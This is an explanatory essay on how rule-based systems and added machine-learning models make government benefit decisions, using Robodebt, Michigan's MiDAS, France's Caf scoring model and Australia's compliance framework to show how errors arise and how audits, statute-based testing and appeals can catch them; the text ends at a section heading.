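# Adding Machine Learning to Automated Government Decisions: How Errors Compound, and What Audits and Appeals Can Correct

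## How an automated government decision is made, and where a learned model is added

An automated government decision is a decision about a person, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a visa or demand money back, in which a computer does some or all of the work. Governments have made decisions this way for decades, mostly with software that applies fixed conditions and compares records between agencies. Since about 2010, some have added models that use past cases to estimate which new cases are likely to contain errors or fraud. More recently, agencies have added generative AI that reads files and drafts text. Agencies usually keep the old system and add the new model to it. The practical questions are whether this makes decisions harder for people to challenge, and which audits and appeals catch the mistakes.

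The decision chain is the sequence that produces one decision: records, rules, selection, an official, a notice and an appeal. An invented case shows how these connect.

### One claim, from records to appeal

Dana works in a warehouse and receives a housing supplement of €400 a month. The law sets an income limit of €1,500 a month, reduces the supplement by 50 cents for every euro above it, and counts wages in the month the claimant earned them. Dana earns €1,400 in February and €1,400 in March and declares both. Because of a payroll problem, the employer pays only €700 in February and adds the missing €700 to the March wage.

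The chain starts with records: Dana's form, the payslips, and the employer's monthly report to the tax office, which lists €700 and then €2,100. The next step is data matching, which means comparing records from two or more sources and acting on the differences. The benefit agency's computer finds that the form and the tax record don't match and, under a written rule, uses the tax record. At €2,100 Dana is €600 over the limit, so the computer cuts the March supplement by €300. Dana gets nothing extra for February, because the supplement for that month was already the full €400.

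A second rule flags any case with a difference above €250 for checking or action. An official with sixty flags to clear that day opens the file, sees the tax office's figure and confirms the result. The agency then sends a notice that Dana owes €300 and has 30 days to appeal. The notice doesn't explain that the computer counted a late wage in the wrong month. The debt stands unless Dana works this out and finds the payslips, in which case a tribunal will probably cancel it.

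The mistake is in a rule that does not match the law, not in the data entry or the arithmetic, so everyone whose employer pays late gets the same kind of false debt.

Dana has a right of appeal but little contestability, which is the practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, dispute them and have the decision changed. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) treats notice as a precondition for any challenge and calls for enough detail to show what a person must present. Sometimes the agency itself cannot explain the decision. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

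An audit is a systematic check of a decision chain by the agency or an outside body, and it does not depend on anyone complaining. An auditor who drew 200 of the supplement's debts at random and found that 30 came from late wages would have found Dana's problem without a complaint from Dana. The agency could then reopen the other cases, which means correcting past decisions on its own initiative.

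### Written rules and learned models

Dana's agency uses a rule-based system, which is software that applies conditions written by people the same way each time. Real systems can be large. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) counted about 1,000 rules in the software that processes bills from doctors and hospitals under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. One rule denies a claim if the programme does not cover the procedure. Another suspends a claim for manual review if the patient died before the date of treatment.

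A learned model is a formula or program that gets its weights from past cases rather than from a programmer. It learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. For the model used by France's family benefit offices, the Caf, the label is whether a household had been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, according to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The agency fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 files that its staff had chosen at random and checked, 18% of which met this definition. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each characteristic and turns the total into a probability. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* calls it a relatively simple machine learning algorithm.

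In the model version for older periods, having a child over 19 at home multiplies a household's odds of a large overpayment by 1.5, and having a guardianship body manage its file multiplies them by 0.3. No statute contains either number. The agency can explain that grown children start earning and parents forget to report it, and that guardians help with the forms. But a household with a grown child may have reported everything correctly.

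Definitions of machine learning vary. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, reserves the term for algorithms that find patterns without people specifying the form of the model or its key variables. The French model barely meets that definition, because staff screened its variables one by one. The distinction matters when an agency has to explain a score, but much less for counting errors, since any model with fitted weights will flag some people who did nothing wrong.

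### Thresholds, base rates and false positives

A model of this kind gives each case a score, and the agency flags cases that score above a threshold it chooses. If 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the base rate, the share of all cases that are wrong or fraudulent, is 10%. If the agency flags 60 of the wrong claims and 90 of the 900 correct ones, those 90 flags on correct claims are false positives. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are in fact wrong, is then 60 out of 150, or 40%.

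| Invented setting | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision | Wrong claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 claims wrong | 60 | 90 | 40% | 40 |
| Same claims, higher threshold | 40 | 20 | 67% | 60 |
| 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, original threshold | 12 | 98 | 11% | 8 |

A higher threshold flags fewer correct claims but misses more wrong ones. The bottom row matters most for fraud detection. The model catches 60% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones, just as in the top row. The only difference is that wrong claims are rarer, so nearly nine in ten flagged claims are correct.

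The same arithmetic applies to flags from written rules. After Michigan automated its unemployment fraud checks in 2013, the state's auditor reviewed 22,000 cases that the system had marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93% of them, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past* (2026). The system's precision, the share of its fraud flags that were correct, was therefore about 7% in those cases.

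Error rates depend on what counts as "wrong". The French base rate of 18% concerns large overpayments, most of them mistakes. In 2024, under the previous version of the model, Caf staff classed as fraud only 7% of the cases that it selected. The error rate of SNAP, the American food aid programme, is also easy to misread. It is a share of money, not of cases, and *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) explains that it counts underpayments as well as overpayments, which result primarily from mistakes.

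### Four places for a learned model

A learned model can first be added where documents and records are read and cleaned. Michigan Advance reported that Michigan's health department uses optical character recognition, software that turns images of text into data, to enter pay stubs into its files, and that staff can verify the result afterwards. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks this among the uses with the least influence on the outcome. That seems right as long as somebody compares the data with the document. If nobody does, and the software reads Dana's €1,400 as €1,900, every later rule will use the wrong figure.

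A learned model can also choose cases to check. The new French model, in use since January 2026, scores every household each month, and inspectors work from a ranked list. The agency also selects files whose records disagree, and it draws 6,000 files a year at random. Checking this random control group in the same way as the other files shows what a model adds and what it misses. The agency fits the model to the random files and then freezes it for several years. This avoids a feedback loop, in which a model is trained on cases it selected itself.

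Caf attributes 92% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 to automatic corrections from data exchanges and under 1%, or 166,000, to the model. Yet 46% of the on-site inspections, which are more intrusive, came from the model. Opponents focus on the scoring itself, which La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) puts at more than 13 million scores a month, and 25 organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, for a ban.

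The next place a model can be added is where it advises an official. In early 2026 Nevada was weeks away from using a Google tool that reads the evidence from an unemployment appeal and drafts a ruling, which a referee must sign, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The contract requires staff to judge nine drafts in ten correct. At exactly that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would reach the referee with a wrong result, and the referee would be the last person in the agency able to notice. The danger here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Nevada has also put the model at the appeal stage, which exists to correct errors made earlier. Other tools have a narrower advisory role. Government Executive (2026) described a pilot in which a caseworker asks a policy question,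 gets an answer with cited sources, and still makes the eligibility decision alone.

Finally, a model can make the decision itself, so that its output takes effect without an official's review. Martin and colleagues call this auto-adjudication and put it at the far end of their range. The clear current examples run on written rules, such as the automatic corrections in France and the Michigan software that denies payment for uncovered procedures. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have said caseworkers still make the decisions when learned tools analyse food aid cases. That is only true in practice if the caseworkers review what the tools produce. If a referee signs every draft without reading it, the model is in effect making the decision, even where the procedure requires a person to make it.

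### Why agencies add a layer instead of replacing the system

One reason is that a learned model cannot replace the old system. A benefit with an income limit of €1,500 needs software that applies the limit, which an estimate cannot do. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) makes a similar distinction between simple rules, which suit eligibility screening, and machine learning, which is good at finding patterns. The French agency pays 13.8 million households and has 700 sworn inspectors, so somebody has to choose whom they visit. The agency cites its limited staff to justify the model.

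Money and old technology are also reasons to add a layer to an existing system. Route Fifty's *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states* (2024) reported that worker shortages and outdated systems make AI attractive, and that policy and money concerns can keep change incremental. A state can buy an extra layer in one budget. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives food aid cases a risk score, and West Virginia's bill for the same product was nearly $900,000, according to Blake.

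Nevada said it wanted its appeals tool because of a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency's chief information officer said that hiring was not necessarily the answer, because few people have the legal knowledge to hear appeals. By the time the tool was nearly ready, the backlog had subsided. The time savings also look uncertain. The Nevada Independent reported that the draft takes five minutes and the human review another 10 to 30, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI. A simple appeal could therefore take longer than before, and only complicated appeals would clearly be faster.

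In the United States, the strongest pressure to add learned models now comes from targets for error and fraud. From October 2027, a new law makes many states pay up to 15% of the cost of food aid if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. In response, Michigan uses a tool that combines AI with written indicators to review cases before payment. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in potential errors, or under $9 per case reviewed. Blake notes that the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases, so outsiders cannot calculate its precision.

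The payment error rate does not count people whom a state wrongly refuses, so a state can cut its bill with a tool that finds overpayments and does nothing for those people. Fraud also gets more attention than the causes of error warrant. Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *SNAP payment error rate* attributes most errors to causes such as incorrect income budgeting, gaps in verification and data entry, yet the department's chief operating officer told state senators that the tool would target the cases "most likely for fraud".

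Supporters of these tools have a fair point that the alternative is also flawed. Martin and colleagues cite federal figures showing that nearly half of food aid refusals in 2022 were either incorrect or lacked proper notice. Coglianese argues that the tools should be compared with the human process as it is, which has its own biases and is often just as hard to explain. An agency can make that comparison only if it has measured its old process, including how many decisions were wrong, which a backlog figure does not show.

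### Most of the known failures came from written rules

The best-known failures came mostly from rule-based systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts with a fixed averaging formula. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, accused more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation in its first two years. As Michigan Advance describes it, MiDAS followed plain rules that treated any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud and averaged a person's income instead of looking at each paycheck. Martin and colleagues nonetheless call it "AI-driven". Zajko observed in 2023 that people increasingly call any automation "AI", and that actual AI was still uncommon in welfare administration.

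Fewer of the prominent cases involve a learned layer. The main ones are a Dutch model that scored childcare benefit claims and a British model that flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. This is a judgement based on well-known cases rather than a count, and it may partly reflect which errors are easier to detect. A formula that sends thousands of people the same false debt leaves evidence that lawyers can use, while a model that sends inspectors to the wrong homes a little too often may leave none.

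The evidence from rule-based failures applies only partly to learned models. Landau and colleagues list several ways a decision can go wrong: the automated part may not reflect the law, the data about the person may be false or irrelevant, or an official may misread the computer's recommendation. These all happen with written rules, so the lessons of Robodebt and MiDAS about them should still hold when an agency adds a model. Two other problems on the list, bad training data and a tool that produces a certain percentage of errors even when everyone does everything right, occur mainly with learned models. A court that struck down the late-wage rule would settle every debt like Dana's at once. But if a learned model had picked Dana for a check, there might be no faulty rule to strike down, and nobody could tell from Dana's file alone whether the flag came from a defect or was one of the 90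 false positives the designers had accepted in advance.

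## Checking the existing rules against the law

A simple test would have caught the rule that gave Dana a false debt. Someone reads the statute, works out by hand what Dana should receive, and compares the answer with what the software pays. An agency that wants to add a learned model should first run this test on its existing rules, because the model will either learn from their results or act on them.

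### From the code to the statute and back

The agency first lists the rules in the code itself, since manuals record only what somebody intended the software to do. Beside each rule, it cites the section of the law that authorises the rule and attaches any relevant legal advice. A person who has not seen the code then writes test cases from the statute, and the agency runs them through the software. Part of the list for Dana's benefit would look like this:

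| Rule in the code | Legal source | Test case | Result by hand | Result from the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take off 50 cents for each euro above €1,500 | Income limit in the statute | Wage of €1,700 | €300 | €300 |
| If the form and the tax record differ, use the tax record | None found | Earns €1,400 in March, and €700 of February's wage arrives late | €400 | €100 |
| Flag differences above €250 | Internal policy | Difference of €700 | Flag | Flag |

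The tax-record rule has no legal source and gives the wrong answer, but it fails the test only because the test case includes a late wage. It would have passed if every employer in the test set had paid on time. The flagging threshold has no basis in statute either, which is acceptable as long as a flag leads only to a check. If a flag could create a debt by itself, the threshold would need legal authority too.

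The agency also has to check in the other direction, from each provision of the statute to the code that carries it out. Otherwise it can trace every rule in the code to a law and still miss a provision that the code leaves out. Where the statute gives an official a choice, there is no single correct answer to calculate, so the agency checks whether the software stops and lets the official choose.

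The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes an official guide that tells Australian agencies to start testing from the legislation, retest after every modification, and monitor the system throughout its life. The guide also advises them not to automate a discretionary decision without independent external legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether a person must make it.

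Checking every rule against the law is a lot of work for a system with about 1,000 rules, like Michigan's Medicaid billing software. It probably makes sense to start with rules that can take money from someone without an official looking at the case.

### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt ran from 2015 and raised debts against current and former income support recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on it in July 2023. Australia calculates income support by the fortnight. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the legal problem was that the Social Security Act 1991 ties the amount to what the person earned in that fortnight, while the tax office's figures, which came from employers, covered a longer period, often a whole year.

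The software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared. If they differed, it asked the person to go online and explain the difference. If the person did not reply, gave no explanation that the system accepted, or simply agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated anything paid above the recalculated amount as a debt.

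Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, and recipients can earn $200 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. Sam earns $2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, or $26,000 in total. The job then ends, and Sam claims the benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Sam receives 13 payments of $600, or $7,800, and is entitled to all of it.

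The employer's return shows $26,000 and gives the period as the whole tax year, which in Australia runs from July to June. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and records Sam as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. That is $800 over the limit, so the benefit falls by $400, from $600 to $200. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $5,200. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which brings the total to $5,720, although Sam owes nothing.

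Hand-worked cases show when the rule fails.

| Invented test case | Benefit due under the statute | Benefit due under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $1,000 every fortnight and claims all year | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Sam, and the employer reports July to December | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Sam, and the employer reports the whole year | $7,800 | $2,600 |
| Earns $2,000 and nothing in alternate fortnights and claims all year | $7,800 | $5,200 |

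Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, which may be why it looked reasonable. It also works for Sam if the employer enters the exact dates, but it fails for a casual worker even when the dates are right. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for many people outside standard full-time work. Averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

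### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, used differences between tax and benefit records to pick about 20,000 files a year for manual review, choosing those most likely to contain large overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

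Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department no longer had to establish that a debt existed; instead, recipients had to disprove it with evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. Letters went to old addresses. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

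These choices made the averaging rule much more harmful. If officers had still been obtaining payslips, they could have corrected a bad first estimate from averaging. Under Robodebt, averaging produced the final figure whenever a person did not respond. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact.

### The warnings that officials ignored

The government had reason to doubt the rule's legality without testing it. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers noted that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, the draft Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.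 Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The 2015 pilots were a second warning. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded from them that about 60% of the planned interventions would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. At that rate, about 520,000 of the original 866,857 cases would have ended in such debts. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. In January 2017 a whistleblower reported that income was being double-counted, penalties were being wrongly applied, and staff could not check the results against evidence people had already supplied.

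That month the department paused the system, and the Ombudsman began an investigation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. The debts then resumed and continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) puts the number of reviews at about 220,000 before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. About four in five reviews therefore came after the scheme's probable illegality had, in the Royal Commission's view, become apparent.

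The Ombudsman reached the wrong conclusion partly because officials withheld evidence. The Royal Commission found that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office, and it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a reply.

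The investigators cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. They referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence. They also made no new recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the relevant ones from the Royal Commission. Their findings concern dishonesty in budget proposals and in dealings with the Ombudsman, so they give no assurance about the rules in other software.

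An agency's own account of its legal position is weak evidence, so a reviewer should ask for every piece of legal advice on a rule, including drafts and advice that the agency later replaced, and for the instructions the lawyers received. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that each new proposal to Cabinet state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question.

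### What the Royal Commission found about automation

The Commission blamed both the people and the design, and found that removing human involvement was a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described rigid business rules that would stay in place until somebody changed them. Under the old process, an officer who noticed that Sam had no job in March could stop. The new system had no such officer, and it applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. The government later repaid $746 million.

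It is less clear that automation caused the illegality. The legal fault was already in the 2014 proposal, and officers who averaged by hand without any other evidence would have broken the same law. Automation reduced the work each case required. Checking 866,857 cases the old way, at 20,000 a year, would have taken more than 40 years, so the promised savings depended on the unlawful shortcut. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

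### The Targeted Compliance Framework: a new law and unchanged software

Robodebt's rule was unlawful from the start, but the cancellation rule in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework matched the statute until Parliament changed the statute. The framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on income support who miss appointments, job searches or other required tasks. Private employment companies, called providers, record each failure as a demerit. Someone with five demerits has an interview, and if the interviewer finds them capable of meeting the requirements, they enter a penalty zone. In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks. The third cancels the payment, so the person has no income for at least four weeks and has to reapply.

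Under the original law, an official at the benefits agency, Services Australia, who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure had to cancel the payment. From 8 April 2022, the official could cancel it, but first had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. The government's explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

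The software did not change. As it had since 2018, it cancelled the payment immediately when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. Officials did not consider the new question, and the software had no step for doing so. By July 2024 it had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the mistake to the drafting of the law. The employment department, which was responsible for the framework, believed that the amendment would support existing practice and require no changes. Its policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on its questions "critically important", but after a meeting in April 2021 it accepted the department's assurance that nothing would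 change.

The quality checks could not find the error because they used the existing process as their standard. The employment department tested its software against its business rules, which the software followed exactly. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the legislation did not support, but it was built on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. A test based on the legislation's new wording would have found the error on the first case, because the official had no way to record "no excuse, but do not cancel".

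Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. It made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman accepted that the right response in September 2023 was unclear, but found that the department knew enough to act without delay once it had the draft advice.

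The framework's history also shows why an agency should test again after each repair. The department had found two earlier programming errors that kept people in the penalty zone too long and affected 1,165 people. Its corrections created a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte, after reviewing the whole system, reported that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

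### The second Ombudsman report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined who had lost money and how the department was compensating them. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

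The department decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion lawfully. It argued that the compensation scheme requires proof of actual loss in each case. The Ombudsman answered that even if an official might lawfully have cancelled a payment, the actual cancellation was unlawful and had immediate consequences for someone who needed the money. By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of about $873,000, an average of roughly $1,450 each.

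The Ombudsman called this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who disagreed with a refusal, or who had further losses such as the cost of borrowing, had to supply evidence about events up to three years old. The government had made the error, but recipients had to prove its effects, much as people had to search for old payslips under Robodebt. The department's first letter to those affected did not tell them when the cancellation had happened.

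Correcting the cancellation rule would not have made the decisions sound, because the rule relied on providers' reports. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the penalty zone and rejected 27% of them, often because the person had been ill or confused about the requirement. The 964 may be only part of the total. The Ombudsman noted concerns about a separate cancellation power and cited a Guardian analysis that estimated that more than 300,000 people had unlawful cancellations.

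The employment department accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reported that the government also set aside $44 million to repair the framework, most of it for human decision-makers who would consider individual circumstances before any reduction or cancellation.

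### Evidence from 71 American court cases

Two Australian scandals cannot show how common these failures are elsewhere. The broadest evidence comes from *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, in which Gules-Guctas analysed 71 US federal and state court dockets, the official records of lawsuits. In each, someone had challenged a decision about disability, unemployment or food benefits that an algorithm helped to make.

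Gules-Guctas found that results departed from the law when something went wrong in translating legal requirements into computer logic, and identified three causes: flawed data, problematic design choices and inherent limits of the system. Robodebt had more than one of these problems, since averaging was a design choice and an employer's vague dates were flawed data that made the effects of averaging worse. The missing step in the compliance framework looks like a design failure, though fixed rules may be unable to express some discretions.

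The study concludes that these errors are a systemic problem of governance, and that legal, organisational and technical oversight must work together instead of repairing faults after they appear. The Australian evidence supports this, since the employment department's lawyers, policy staff and software testers each left the key question to somebody else. But court records contain only the cases that people brought, so they are good evidence of how systems fail but poor evidence of how often. They probably underrepresent small losses and errors that the people affected never noticed.

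### What a learned model inherits

If an agency adds a learned model without correcting a bad rule, the model can pick up the rule's error from its training data. Suppose an agency trains a model to predict overpayments, using 10,000 past cases that it decided by averaging. In this invented example, the true overpayment rate is 10% whether or not a person's wages are steady. Averaging finds every real overpayment, but it also records a false one for half of the people with uneven wages who received the right amount.

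| Group | Cases | Really overpaid | Recorded as overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Uneven wages | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 1,100 (55%) |

The model learns from these records that people with uneven wages are five and a half times as likely to have been overpaid. If the agency checks 1,000 people with uneven wages because they have the highest scores, about 100 will really have been overpaid, a precision of 10%, which is no better than picking names at random. But if the agency tests the model on other past cases labelled the same way, the precision will appear to be 55%. The test cannot reveal the fault because its labels come from the same unlawful rule.

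The agency could avoid this by having staff recalculate a sample of old cases from the statute, then training the model on the corrected results. Labels from staff checks, like those used to train the French model, do not copy an automated rule, but they still depend on the staff applying the law correctly.

An agency can also use a model after applying the rule, to choose which results to pursue. Averaging would flag the 1,100 people in the bottom row, of whom 900 owe nothing. Suppose a model trained on correct labels picks out 60% of the real overpayments and 10% of the false ones. The agency would then pursue 210 people, of whom 90 owe nothing. This would greatly reduce the harm, but those 90 people would still face unlawful debts, and the amounts for the other 120 could be wrong because the agency calculated them by averaging.

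The Royal Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could do even more damage than Robodebt, because it acts quickly and at scale and its failures would be harder to trace. This was a prediction, not a finding about an existing system, but the averaging example gives it some support. Sam could disprove the debt with payslips, but showing that a model had learned to flag people with uneven wages would require its training data and a set of correctly decided cases.

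A change in the law also makes past decisions unsuitable as training examples. Until April 2022, the law behind the compliance framework required cancellation when there was no reasonable excuse. Cancellation then became discretionary, but the software still imposed it. The records therefore contain no case in which an official found no reasonable excuse and decided to let the payment continue. A model trained on them to recommend whether to cancel would always recommend cancellation. An agency can spot this problem if its list of rules includes the date each legal source took effect, and can then leave out decisions made under the old law or under software that did not apply the new one. The agency would then have no decisions to train on until officials had exercised the discretion themselves for some time.

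## Measuring the errors in the records and in past decisions

Testing rules against the law finds faults that repeat in every similar case, but it does not find a payslip filed under the wrong name or show how many decisions are wrong. An agency needs that number before it adds a learned model, because the model's precision depends on it. In the earlier invented example, the same model had a precision of 40% when 100 claims in 1,000 were wrong and 11% when 20 were. A supplier cannot know which of these error rates describes the agency's own claims. Without a measurement of the old process, the agency also cannot tell later whether the model improved it.

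### How to sample past decisions

The agency lists every decision from a period, such as a year, and uses a random number generator to pick the files to review. It should not use complaints, appeals or fraud flags as the sample, because those cases are not representative. A reviewer who has not seen the original result then decides each case again from the evidence, which may mean asking an employer for weekly pay figures or telephoning the claimant. The reviewer applies the statute instead of the agency's business rules, since checks against business rules missed the unlawful cancellations in Australia.

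The reviewer also notes whether the record was wrong or the agency made a wrong decision from a correct record, because better data entry fixes only errors in the record.

Payments and refusals need separate samples. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, pays 80,000 and refuses 20,000, and reviews 400 of each:

| Invented sample | Files reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions in the year |
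|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 paid claims | 400 | 40 | 10%, ±2.9 points | 5,600 to 10,400 |
| 20,000 refused claims | 400 | 60 | 15%, ±3.5 points | 2,300 to 3,700 |

The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of files. In about 95 samples out of 100, the sample's error rate falls within that distance of the true rate. A single sample of 800 from all claims would contain only about 160 refusals, and the margin for refusals would grow to 5.5 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many files. The total number of claims hardly matters, so a small agency needs almost as large a sample as a big one. If reviewers find no errors in 200 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

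Some files will lack the evidence needed to tell whether the decision was right. If reviewers find that 40 of 400 paid claims were wrong and cannot settle another 20, the agency should report that between 10% and 15% of the sample was wrong, rather than count the unsettled files as correct.

These margins also make the model's precision uncertain. If the true error rate is anywhere between 7% and 13%, a model that catches 60% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones would have a precision between 31% and 47%. That range may be too wide for planning staffing, in which case the agency needs a larger sample.

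### The yearly measurements in the UK and the United States

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions publishes estimates of fraud and error in benefit payments every year, based on a random sample of claims. It reports overpayments and underpayments separately, with a range for each, and separates fraud from claimants' mistakes and its own. The sample comes from claims in payment, so the estimates do not measure how many people the department wrongly refused.

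The Benefits Accuracy Measurement programme for American unemployment insurance draws a random sample of claims in each state, including refused claims, and auditors check both the claimant's data and the agency's decision for errors. *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance* (Young, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2022) analysed 779,598 of these audits from 2002 to 2018. The auditors had found no error in 80.7%, an overpayment in 9.6%, an underpayment in 7.6%, and a mistake that did not affect payment in 2.1%. These figures pool samples from states of very different sizes, so they are not a national error rate.

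Overpayments were only about 1.3 times as common as underpayments, but they totaled $69 million, compared with $5 million for underpayments. An agency that measures only money will see little reason to look for people it has underpaid. Congress has passed several laws that push states to find and recover overpayments, but none that does the same for underpayments. Young and colleagues suspect that the audit rules may lead auditors to find more overpayments, which would skew even a random sample.

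### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

Michigan learned the error rate of its automated fraud findings only after making tens of thousands of them. Its MiDAS software compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed. The complaint summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) alleges that the software spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's wages. Someone who earned $600 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned $277 in every week of the claim.

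The same court described the next steps in its 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. When MiDAS detected a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. The software had no way to determine intent, but it recorded that a person had intentionally misled the agency if they did not reply. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said the mistake was not intentional.

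A consultant, CSG, had advised the agency to state the possible overpayment and penalty on the form and to make clear that a reply was required. The agency's new form did neither. CSG also wanted an examiner to review the system's recommended decisions. But it had recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable figures, and had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

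After a fraud finding, the agency sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. One gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid, but not for thinking the person had acted deliberately. In a third document, the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. The person had 30 days to appeal, and the agency did not mention in the notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. If the person did not appeal, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

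Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, after a former employer said she had quit voluntarily, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer. A year later the agency found she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted in testimony that the questionnaire and notices were in the account, and said she had not been reading the agency's letters because she was no longer seeking benefits.

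### Records that the software could not read

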